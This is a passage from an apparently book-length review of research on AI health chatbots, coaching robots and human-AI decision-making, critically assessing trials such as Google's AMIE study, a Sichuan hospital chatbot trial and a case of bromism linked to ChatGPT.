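The measured accuracy of AMIE's list may also be too high. Three doctors established the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks after the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed it, so they relied largely on the judgement of the treating doctor, who may have read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. If the list influenced the doctor, the two would agree more often without AMIE being more accurate. AMIE did somewhat better in these 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although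 this could also be because the untested complaints were simpler.

Eight physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. A plan that is too expensive or too hard for the patient to follow can fail even if it is medically sound. The doctors could read AMIE's transcript, so the two sets of advice were not independent, and AMIE could not examine anyone.

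AMIE's uncertainty fell during a conversation by a similar amount whether or not its final list of diagnoses contained the correct one. A patient who watched it narrow down the possibilities would therefore learn little about whether to believe it.

Machine advice can also lean consistently in one direction. In the Chinese trial, the chatbot brought up medication in 59% of exchanges and diagnostic tests in 58%, although patients mentioned each in only about a tenth. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Most mentions of either kind of medicine came with a caution, such as a warning about side effects or taking it without a doctor's advice.

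Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of legal liability. A company risks blame if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, whereas patients and hospitals pay for an unnecessary test. To check whether other chatbots showed the same pattern, the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six more models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model recommended tests without a caution in at least 92% of mentions, but the rate for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that the models would not differ so much if their caution simply reflected the medical evidence.

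This argument works well for the amount of caution but less well for its direction. Every model leaned the same way, and some of that is medically sound, because a program that can't examine a patient has good reason to be careful about antibiotics and to suggest a test. Some of the variation also comes from how the researchers classified the replies. They counted phrases like "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations, which raised the figure for GPT-4o.

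Users may not expect a machine's advice to be biased. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 US adults in which respondents considered language models less useful than search engines for health questions, but less biased. A patient who gets a cautious reply about a particular drug could easily take the caution as a judgement about that drug, when the chatbot gives cautious replies about nearly all drugs.

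### What the patient understands

According to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), some participants in the Oxford study struggled to interpret the options a chatbot offered, and others misunderstood or ignored its advice. If a chatbot lists five possible conditions, including the right one, the user still has to choose between them with little medical knowledge. A longer list is more likely to include the right condition but makes the choice harder.

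The Boston study can't show how well patients understood AMIE on their own. A physician watched every chat live over a video link, ready to stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became very distressed or asked to end it. As soon as the chat finished, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, which would mean a serious number of stops in a service with thousands of patients a day.

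Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added remarks in three cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. It also notes that Google's parent company funded the study.

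Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether they understood their condition better, or received better care, than they would have without it. Their attitudes towards AI became more positive after the chat, but the study can't separate AMIE's effect from that of a friendly conversation with a physician immediately afterwards. Doctors found the material helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 visits for which they answered the survey and had read it, which is encouraging evidence for the summary as a tool for doctors.

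### What happens at the appointment

The Chinese trial did have a comparison group, and the researchers recorded what doctors and patients went on to do. It ran at a large public hospital in Sichuan in June and early July 2025. Consultations there last about nine minutes, and patients usually book a specialist without seeing a family doctor first. When someone booked online with one of 117 participating doctors, a random draw determined whether they received a link to the chatbot. The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits, half of them with a link. When patients received a link, they used the chatbot before only 17% of visits.

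Researchers can't simply compare chatbot users with non-users. Users were younger than other patients and more often male, employed and new to the hospital, and researchers don't know who in the group without a link would have used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore compared everyone who received a link with everyone who did not, and then estimated the effect on those who used it.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of sending the link | Estimated effect of using the chatbot |
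|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Another visit within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

87% of visits led to a prescription and 23% to a test. Total spending did not change detectably. The fall in return visits is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities between patients of the same doctor.

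The second column is roughly the first divided by the share of patients who used the chatbot (4.6 ÷ 0.17 = 27). A fall of 27 percentage points is very large for a chat that usually consisted of one message and one reply. The calculation assumes that the link had no effect on patients who ignored it. If the hospital's message about the tool influenced some of them, the estimate is too high. The first column does not depend on this assumption, so it is safer to quote.

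Patients can't prescribe drugs or order tests, so the chatbot could influence these decisions only through the doctor. In the follow-up survey, 81% of chatbot users reported telling their doctor that they had used it. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, and largely absent among those who wanted patients to follow instructions strictly. The same advice could therefore lead to different results depending on the patient's doctor.

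The shift may or may not have been good for patients. Overprescribing is a known problem in China, and prescriptions fell most among doctors who had previously prescribed the most. But hospital records do not show which of the dropped prescriptions were unnecessary, or how many of the extra tests found something that mattered.

### Intentions and behaviour

In the survey, 83.3% of patients who received the link were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of the others. Those who received the link were also less likely to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice (84.5% against 90%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have raised expectations that a short consultation could not meet.

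These survey results are much weaker evidence than the results from the records. Only 13% of patients responded, and fewer did so in the group with the link. The drop is also suspiciously large. If only 17% of the respondents in that group had used the chatbot, and the link had not affected the rest, the share of users who intended to comply fully would have had to fall by about 32 points. More probably, chatbot users were overrepresented among the respondents, or the two groups of respondents differed in some other way.

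The hospital's records show no detectable difference in whether patients bought the medicines and completed the tests that doctors had ordered. The lower compliance therefore refers to what patients said they would do. It might still matter, because a patient can buy tablets and not take them, which the hospital's records would not show. Doctors who saw patients from the chatbot group also reported lower adherence, although they found their patients somewhat clearer about their symptoms. Both differences are tentative because only 171 doctors took part in that survey.

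The effect on doctors ended with the experiment. They did not treat their other patients differently while it was running, and afterwards their prescribing and testing matched those of doctors who had never seen a patient with the link. Among patients, the effect on testing may have lasted. Three to six months later, visits by those who had received the link were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test, though the difference in prescriptions had disappeared. The later testing result is only marginally significant, and the patients may have been using other chatbots in the meantime.

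Outside hospitals, researchers mostly have to ask people what they did. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024 about where they had looked for health information in the past year. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot, 30 said they had followed its advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it.

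| Source | Users | Followed the advice | Cross-checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 63% | 49% |
| Health websites | 203 | 65% | 31% |
| Social media | 119 | 50% | 36% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 48% | 19% |

Yun and Bickmore see the low rates for chatbots as a sign of caution. Caution could explain the third column but not the fourth, since a cautious person would check more. With 63 users, the true share who follow a chatbot's advice could be between about 36% and 60%, so it may be no lower than for social media. None of the people who described how they checked a chatbot's advice mentioned asking a health professional, which was the most common way to check search engine results.

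The survey did not establish whether the advice was right or how much was at stake. A third of the chatbot users had asked about fitness, and following a suggestion to walk more is much less risky than changing the dose of a heart medicine. The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

### A man who replaced his table salt

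A case from a medical journal shows how failures at several stages can combine. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape from the hospital. He had bromism, a form of bromide poisoning that was common in the early 20th century, when many sedatives contained bromide.

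As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The report gives strong evidence that the man had bromide poisoning. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He improved with treatment during a three-week hospital stay and was still well, without antipsychotic medication, two weeks after leaving.

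The chatbot's part is much less certain. The doctors did not have a record of the conversation, so they relied on the account of a man who was recovering from psychosis. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The idea of giving up chloride was the man's own, and the test shows only that he could have received such an answer, not that he did or that he would not have taken bromide without it.

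If the conversation went as the doctors suspect, the chatbot may have given a correct answer to a different question. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man may not have said that he wanted to eat it, and the chatbot apparently didn't ask. He then took a statement about chemistry as dietary advice and followed it every day.

One case can't show how often this happens. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, and one poisoning among so many users is compatible with a very low risk. But doctors may miss other cases. This man at first told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements, and the chatbot came up only after he had improved. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a newspaper for sensationalising a less dramatic report with a headline that blamed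 "dangerous ChatGPT advice".

The case is more useful as a warning about a specific failure, in which a chatbot suggests replacing one chemical with another without first asking about the purpose. Developers can test for this. Doctors can ask patients where they get their health information, as Eichenberger and colleagues recommend. An OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science in 2025 that the company was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice (*Man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt ended up hospitalized*). That could help, but a general reminder to see a doctor is less likely to stop someone than a plain statement that sodium bromide is poisonous.

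### Urgent, routine and chronic questions

None of this evidence supports using a chatbot to rule out an emergency. The older models in the Oxford study often recommended the wrong action even when given all the facts, and the people who used them did even worse. The Boston study's more reassuring results come from patients who clinic staff had already decided did not need emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can underestimate how urgent a problem is.

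A missed emergency is usually far worse than a needless visit, so a recommendation to wait needs much stronger support than a recommendation to get help now. A chatbot can't provide that support when the user may have left out the decisive symptom. Someone with severe chest pain or sudden weakness on one side should call an ambulance rather than spend time improving their question.

For routine problems, the best-supported use of a chatbot is preparing for an appointment. The patient can list symptoms, medicines and past illnesses, ask the chatbot what else would be relevant, and take the resulting summary to the doctor. Errors matter less here because the doctor can correct them after examining the patient. The Chinese trial suggests that patients should still watch for bias in the advice. If a chatbot warns against a drug or suggests a test, the patient can ask the doctor what it would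 be expected to achieve in their case and what would happen without it.

Many routine health questions never reach a doctor. For a cold or a mild stomach upset, a wrong answer will usually do little harm, and a chatbot may be a convenient place to start. But the Oxford study gives no reason to expect people to make better decisions with a chatbot than with an ordinary search, at least for the models of 2024.

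Advice about chronic conditions is different because the person acts on it repeatedly. A single pinch of sodium bromide would probably have done the man no noticeable harm, but three months of it put him in hospital. Slow harm is also hard to recognise. He had noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep and unusual thirst, none of which points clearly to a change in diet. None of these studies set out to follow people managing a long-term illness with a chatbot's help, so they give little basis for estimating how often such advice goes wrong.

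Anyone who plans a lasting change to their diet or medicines on a machine's advice should therefore check it with a doctor or pharmacist first, even if the advice seems harmless. They should name the exact substance and dose, since a pharmacist who heard only "I'm cutting down on salt" would not have known about the bromide. It also helps to agree in advance on what to monitor, such as blood pressure or blood test results, and when to stop if the results get worse.

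## Robots and chatbots as coaches in daily life

The man with bromism replaced his table salt for three months without anyone checking on him. A coach, by contrast, not only makes recommendations but also sets a goal, reminds the person of it, monitors what they do and comments on it. Over the weeks, the person may also grow attached to the coach. All this can keep someone following a plan, good or bad, long after they would have forgotten a single recommendation.

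### Goals, reminders and feedback

Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues (2021), in *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World*, describe how a NAO, a small humanoid robot, coached heart patients at a clinic in Bogotá. The robot stood beside the treadmill and began each session by announcing the speed and slope. Sensors tracked the patient's heart rate, steps and head position. Every five minutes the robot offered encouragement, such as "You can do it!", and every seven minutes it asked the patient to rate their effort. If the patient looked down, which can cause dizziness and falls, the robot asked them to look straight ahead. When the heart rate passed a warning level that a doctor had set, it asked whether the patient felt well. At a critical level it called the staff, and it repeated the call until one of them touched its head.

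Doctors had planned the exercise, so the robot only had to help patients stick to it. A chatbot coach may also write the plan, in which case perhaps no qualified person has checked whether it's worth following.

Adherence is how much of a plan a person carries out. Suppose a walking plan would lower a man's blood pressure by 10 points if he followed it fully, and by proportionally less if he followed part of it. A coach that raises his adherence from 40% to 60% raises the benefit from 4 points to 6. If walking doesn't affect his blood pressure, higher adherence won't lower it. If the plan is damaging his knee, the same rise in adherence increases the damage by half.

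A person's bond with the coach can also raise adherence. In *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health*, Szondy and Fazekas (2024) argue that attachment is a basic part of any helping relationship, and that a coach needs more of it than an interviewer but less than a companion or a therapist. They cite a study of Autom, a robot that tracked people's weight loss and gave feedback. People felt close to it and found it more engaging than a computer or paper log. That closeness isn't evidence of good advice, since they could have felt just as close to a robot that gave them the wrong calorie target.

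An advantage of repeated contact over a single recommendation is that the coach can correct a mistake. If a diet has not reduced someone's weight after a month, the coach can change the diet. To do this, it has to monitor results as well as whether the person follows its advice. A doll that records only whether its owner takes her tablets would not detect that the prescription was wrong, even if she took every one.

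Designers can also limit the topics a coach handles. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes voice software, with no robot, that checks on older people's mood and memory and guides them through activities such as reminiscence and physical exercise. During check-ins, its follow-up questions cover only a problem's frequency, timing, duration, severity and effect on daily life. If the user asks for medical advice, the software explains its limits and returns to the session's goals. This keeps the coach within its competence, but someone else then has to handle the medical question.

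### Thirty heart patients

Céspedes and colleagues cite research in which 24% to 50% of patients enrolled in cardiac rehabilitation dropped out. To test whether a robot could reduce dropout, they recruited 15 patients to exercise with one and 15 to exercise without one, for up to 36 sessions. The patients without the robot used the same sensors and tablet but received no automated feedback or encouragement.

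| | With the robot | Without the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 15 | 15 |
| Dropped out | 3 (20%) | 5 (33%) |
| Stopped for reasons beyond their control | 1 | 1 |
| Completed the programme | 11 | 9 |
| Average time to complete it | 4.6 months | 4.7 months |

The published claim that the robot increased adherence by 13.3% is based on a difference of two patients between the groups. If the robot had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of two or more patients about 68% of the time. A trial would need about 170 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in dropouts from 33% to 20%.

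The patients with the robot finished only a few days sooner than the other patients in the study. Fourteen patients outside the study averaged 5.7 months, according to the clinic's records, so taking part in a study may have mattered more than having a robot.

The main health measure was how far a patient's heart rate fell in the minute after exercise. A larger fall suggests a better recovery. Among those who completed the programme, this measure rose by 136% in the robot group and 68% in the other group between the first six sessions and the last six. However, the change over time did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.23).

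The two groups were not well matched either. Six of the 11 patients who finished with the robot were obese, compared with none of the nine who finished without it. The description of the study's design does not mention random assignment. The study ran for two and a half years in a busy clinic, so it is good evidence that a robot can do this job, but it is weak evidence that patients recover better with one.

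### Many measures in small trials

Trials in this field are usually small. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) reviewed 27 randomised trials in which physical robots used conversation or other social interaction to improve people's health or well-being. Twelve trials involved older adults, nine involved autistic children, and six involved other children. The trials had between 5 and 415 participants, with a median of 34. Only six trials followed up with participants after the programme ended, and none did so more than 12 weeks later. None of the robots could adapt its replies to what people said without human help, and the review predates robots that run on language models.

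Every trial reported some positive result, but most also had measures on which the robot made no difference or did worse than the alternative. A trial with many measures will often produce a positive result by luck. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

One of the reviewed trials shows how people can enjoy a robot more without gaining more from it. Robots gave diabetes quizzes to 17 Dutch children with type 1 diabetes, while 11 others had neither a robot nor a quiz. The children who took the quizzes learned more about diabetes. Some had a robot that used their name, mentioned their favourite activity and showed their favourite colour in its eyes, and they reported more pleasure than the children with a plain robot but did not learn more. The trial can't show that the children needed a robot, since a paper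 quiz might have taught them as much.

### Exercises between therapy sessions

Robinson and colleagues found no trials with young adults. In *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (2026), Konijn, Peeper and colleagues later tested a robot with students. CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question distressing thoughts and change unhelpful habits. Online versions without a therapist are cheap, but many users stop early.

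In the first experiment, 39 students who felt lonely during the COVID-19 pandemic had three short sessions within a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to a physical NAO robot, an avatar on a website or the same website with only text. The reported statistics imply 13 students in each group. Between sessions, the students were supposed to keep a diary of distressing thoughts, asking whether each was a fact or an opinion, and later to practise slow breathing. They then rated from 1 to 6 to what extent they had done each exercise.

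| Exercise | Physical robot | Avatar on a screen | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 3.85 | 2.23 | 1.62 |
| Breathing | 5.08 | 3.08 | 1.77 |

The robot may not have caused these large differences. Students in the robot group had to travel to it for every session, while the others took part wherever they liked. People who travel three times in a week for a programme may take the exercises more seriously, or be more reluctant to admit that they skipped them. Nobody checked the diaries, because the researchers had promised to keep them private.

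The students with the robot also felt a stronger bond with it, and Konijn and colleagues conclude that this bond helps explain their higher adherence. They measured the bond only once, after the last session, so it is also possible that doing the exercises strengthened the bond. Loneliness fell slightly over the week, from 3.41 to 2.97 on a scale up to 6, with no detectable difference between the groups.

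In the second experiment, all 22 students came to a laboratory, which removed the difference in travel. They had three sessions based on an existing online programme for low mood, twelve with the robot and ten with a laptop that showed a picture of the same robot. This time, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they had thought about the advice or acted on it (p = 0.47), or in how their mood changed. However, the robot group reported a stronger bond and more satisfaction.

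Nobody in the robot group dropped out, whereas two of the ten students in the laptop group did. Konijn and colleagues count this as evidence of better adherence, and they found a statistically significant difference in completed sessions. But if two of the 22 students were going to drop out whichever device they used, both would be in the laptop group by chance about 19% of the time.

The big gap in reported exercise therefore did not reappear when everyone had to travel. The second experiment also used a different programme and different questions. It had about half the planned number of students, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. Its clearest result is that students liked the robot more, but this may not be due to the robot's body, because the robot spoke and gestured while the picture on the laptop did not.

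### Reminders and company for older people

*Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* lists reminders about medicines and appointments among the things such robots can offer. But recent studies of robots for older people mostly report on loneliness, mood, mental ability and satisfaction, so they give little idea of whether people with a robot are more likely to take their medicines.

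Some results with care robots are encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had a care robot. Isolation, loneliness and depression improved more in the robot group, and in interviews people said the robot had helped them get back into a routine. The review also reports that loneliness and depression fell in some groups of people using the Hyodol doll, but the changes were not statistically significant.

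Six of the nine studies in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* found a significant reduction in loneliness. The other three did not, possibly because they were shorter or smaller or gave people less contact with the technology. A device may not need a robot's body to reduce loneliness. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* notes that people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using Amazon's Alexa, a voice assistant in a loudspeaker.

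*Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (Lim and Oh, 2025) reports a large effect in a trial of 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at South Korean day care centres. Half of them took part in a programme with a physical robot called PIO, and their average score for mental ability rose from 18.1 to 21.9. The score of the other half, who received the usual care, hardly changed. However, the programme also gave the first group twelve 50-minute sessions of organised activity over six weeks, and the trial can't show how much of the improvement people would have made if a member of staff had led the sessions.

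There is especially little evidence about long-term use at home. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* follows five Japanese women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who lived with a small talking robot. They enjoyed the conversations and found the robot easy to use, and four wanted to keep it. Their scores on standard psychological scales did not consistently improve. Five cases without a comparison group aren't enough to tell whether the robot helped, because at that age a stable score might itself be a good result. The cases do show that people can stay fond of a robot after the novelty has worn off.

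Manufacturers can collect opinions more easily than they can measure health. *Reimagining Resilience in Aging* cites figures showing that 80% of test users said they felt less lonely with ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations and suggests activities. This figure does not show how many would have said the same after a month of regular phone calls.

To test whether reminders help people take their medicines, researchers could use bottles that record each opening, and compare people who get reminders with people who don't. They would also need to know why people miss doses. A reminder can help someone who forgets, but someone who has stopped taking a tablet because it makes her feel sick needs to talk to her doctor. If the robot keeps reminding her until she gives in, her adherence will improve but the tablet will still make her feel sick.

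### Personal advice on health, work and relationships

Chatbots also advise people on careers, relationships and habits, where there is often no agreed right answer. Researchers can still study whether people follow the advice and how they feel afterwards. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied both in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, with 2,302 participants chosen to represent the UK population. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

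Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions the chatbot discussed the chosen topic, and its instructions about safety, practical steps and the use of personal information varied between versions. In the ninth, the control, it discussed the participant's hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

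By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions in conversations about hobbies, and 59.5% of the people in those conversations said they had followed them. When the chatbot had access to personal information, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

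These are people's own reports, and some will have wanted to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The figures may also include people who would have done the same thing without the chatbot. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests the chatbot gave at least some of them a new idea.

The people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who talked about hobbies, but there was no detectable difference at the follow-up. The estimated gap in the change in well-being was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). If the researchers scaled their measure to a standard deviation of about 1, as is usual, this rules out all but a very small average benefit from discussing a problem rather than hobbies.

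Both groups in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can only compare two kinds of conversation. Luettgau and colleagues report that well-being returned roughly to its starting level in both groups, which makes a lasting benefit from either kind unlikely. However, a general measure of well-being could miss a narrower gain. For example, a man who finally arranges a difficult talk with his manager may have solved a real problem without feeling happier two weeks later.

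The researchers judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, though 22 participants would have received at least one without an automatic filter. We can infer little from this about people in a crisis or about conversations that last for months, and the other messages weren't necessarily helpful.

People who followed the advice reported greater gains in well-being than people who did not. The same pattern appeared in the hobby group, where it was if anything stronger, so it does not prove that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something may both act on suggestions and feel better for other reasons.

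A coaching company that compares its most faithful users with those who gave up will find that the faithful users did better, even if its coach is useless. A similar difference appeared among men given a placebo in the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs. The trial reported in 1980 that about 15% of the men who took the placebo regularly died within five years, compared with 28% of those who often missed doses. The tablets had no active ingredient, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

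### Advice that reads well

Written advice from chatbots can seem very good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from the website Reddit. For each request, they collected the most popular human reply, another highly rated one, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Then 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, judged the replies without being told where they came from.

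The judges preferred the chatbots' replies, which they found more likely to work, clearer, more supportive and better suited to the person. This preference grew when the researchers asked the judges to imagine someone following each piece of advice for several months.

This does not conflict with the British trial, because the two studies measured different things. The judges in the study by Kumar and colleagues read advice to strangers and predicted its benefits. As professionals, they may be better at this than most people, but nobody followed the advice, so their predictions were not tested.

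The length of the replies may have influenced the judges. In a later experiment, 49 judges compared edited versions of the replies. Human replies that a language model had expanded to an average of 317 words ranked highest overall. Human replies that the model had edited according to experts' suggestions averaged 120 words and ranked last. The editing also changed the content, so length may not explain the ranking. A longer reply can easily seem more thorough, but the person who has to act on it might do better with one clear step.

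Kumar and colleagues also asked 148 students which kind of chatbot they would choose for a personal problem. Fewer than half chose one designed as a coach, and students with more trust in AI tended to prefer one designed as a friend. A company that builds what its users prefer could therefore end up with a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to but not particularly good at helping them change their habits.

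People may also come to see a chatbot differently when they talk to it every day. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a questionnaire, and a third had neither. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than its access to personal information did. The study also found that asking a machine for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people.

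The researchers assigned the personal information at random, but everyone had five conversations, so the evidence on repeated exposure is weaker. Some of the change might come from answering the same questions every day. Still, if people feel closer to a chatbot only because they keep using it, that closeness is a poor guide to whether its advice has helped them.

### What to compare a coaching robot with

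A trial's result depends heavily on what the other group gets. Suppose a company wants to test a robot that encourages older people to walk. It could choose any of these comparisons:

| What the other group gets | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Their usual care | Whether the whole service helps |
| The same plan, voice and reminders from a tablet | Whether the robot's body helps |
| The same plan, with regular calls from a person | Whether the robot does better or worse than human support |
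| The same robot, talking about hobbies | Whether the coaching helps, beyond the company |

A city deciding whether to buy the service needs the first comparison, and also the second because tablets are cheaper. The heart clinic's study came close to the first, but it could not separate the effect of the robot from that of the feedback because the other patients received neither. The British trial made the fourth comparison with software alone, and found more reported action but no greater well-being.

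Some services combine a machine with human contact. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, tested BOCCO emo, a small robot, with lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo. It reminded them of daily tasks and put them in touch with human operators and relatives. A trial would have to give another group the same human contact by telephone to find out what the robot itself adds.

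Researchers should measure adherence, satisfaction and benefit separately. If a robot coaches people to walk more, a step counter can record how much they walk, a questionnaire can ask whether they like the robot, and an examiner who doesn't know which people had the robot can test their fitness. If people walk more but are no fitter, the plan needs to change. If they like the robot but don't walk more, the coaching has failed, although they may still value the company. If they are fitter but find the robot unbearable, they will probably stop using it after the trial.

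The analysis should include everyone who started. If 100 people begin with the robot and the 40 who find the walks hardest give up, the remaining 60 will be fitter on average than the original 100, even if the robot helped no one. In the heart study, the comparison of recovery covered only the 20 patients who finished.

A trial should also continue after the robot has gone, because some people will have formed a habit and will keep walking, while others will stop once the reminders end. Losing the robot may affect people in other ways too. Kim Choong-ki, for example, felt empty when his doll was away for repairs.

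## Designing advice so that people follow it when it is right

A more persuasive machine usually gets people to accept more of its right advice and more of its wrong advice. Designers have tried to affect one without the other by changing what the machine displays or when the person sees it. A remedy succeeds if people accept more right advice without giving up more of their own right answers, or keep more of their own right answers without rejecting more right advice. Nearly all the evidence comes from software on a screen.

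### Complementarity

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together decide better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests for it across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People did considerably better with a machine's help than on their own, by about 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. On average, it would have been better to leave the decision to whichever was more accurate. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the improvement over the person alone is the more useful figure.

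The result depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but did 0.54 worse than the machine alone when the machine was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the software with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the software 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the software.

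Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a pair does better than both of its members. They start with the case where the person always keeps an answer that the machine shares. Everything then depends on the disagreements, and two conditions must hold:

- The pair beats the machine if *right answers kept* > *right advice rejected*.
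- The pair beats the person if *right advice accepted* > *right answers given up*.

The woman in the earlier example got 70 of 100 questions right on her own, and her machine got 90. With the machine's advice she got 85. She got 5 fewer than the machine because she rejected right advice 9 times and kept a right answer against wrong advice only 4 times. The advice still raised her own score by 15, since she used it to correct 18 wrong answers and gave up 3 right ones. If she had rejected right advice only 3 times, she would have got 91, more than either she or the machine got alone.

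People occasionally reject their own initial answer even when the machine agrees with it. To account for this, the left side of each condition must also include cases where both were wrong but the final decision was right, and the right side must also include cases where both were right but the final decision was wrong.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven datasets from clinicians who made a diagnosis, saw the advice of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts and cover only cases where the clinician and the machine disagreed.

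| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Right advice accepted | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
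| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Clinicians and the machine together did better than either alone in the last three tasks, which are also the three where the clinicians were more accurate than the machine. This agrees with the earlier meta-analysis. The large gain on spinal X-rays is based on only 288 decisions.

By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in the first four tasks kept at least 84% of their right answers when the machine was wrong, but accepted at most 41% of its right advice. This suggests that they did worse than the machine because they relied on it too little. Campagner and colleagues instead describe these tasks as a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. A remedy that made the clinicians more sceptical of the machine would probably have made their decisions worse.

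### Stated confidence

A machine's confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often it is right. But a machine that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every recommendation is calibrated too, and that figure doesn't help people decide which recommendations to reject.

Suppose instead that a machine gives half its advice with 98% confidence and half with 62%, and that both figures are accurate. A person who is right 70% of the time in both halves should follow the machine in the first and keep her own answers in the second. Over 100 questions she would get 49 + 35 = 84 right, compared with 80 for the machine and 70 for her alone. This gain disappears if the questions that are hard for the machine are also hard for her. If she is right 85% of the time in the machine's confident half and 55% in the other, she should follow it throughout, and she would get 80 right,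 the same as the machine.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which something similar seems to have happened. People accepted recommendations more readily when the displayed confidence was high, but their decisions did not improve, because they too struggled with the cases where the machine's confidence was low.

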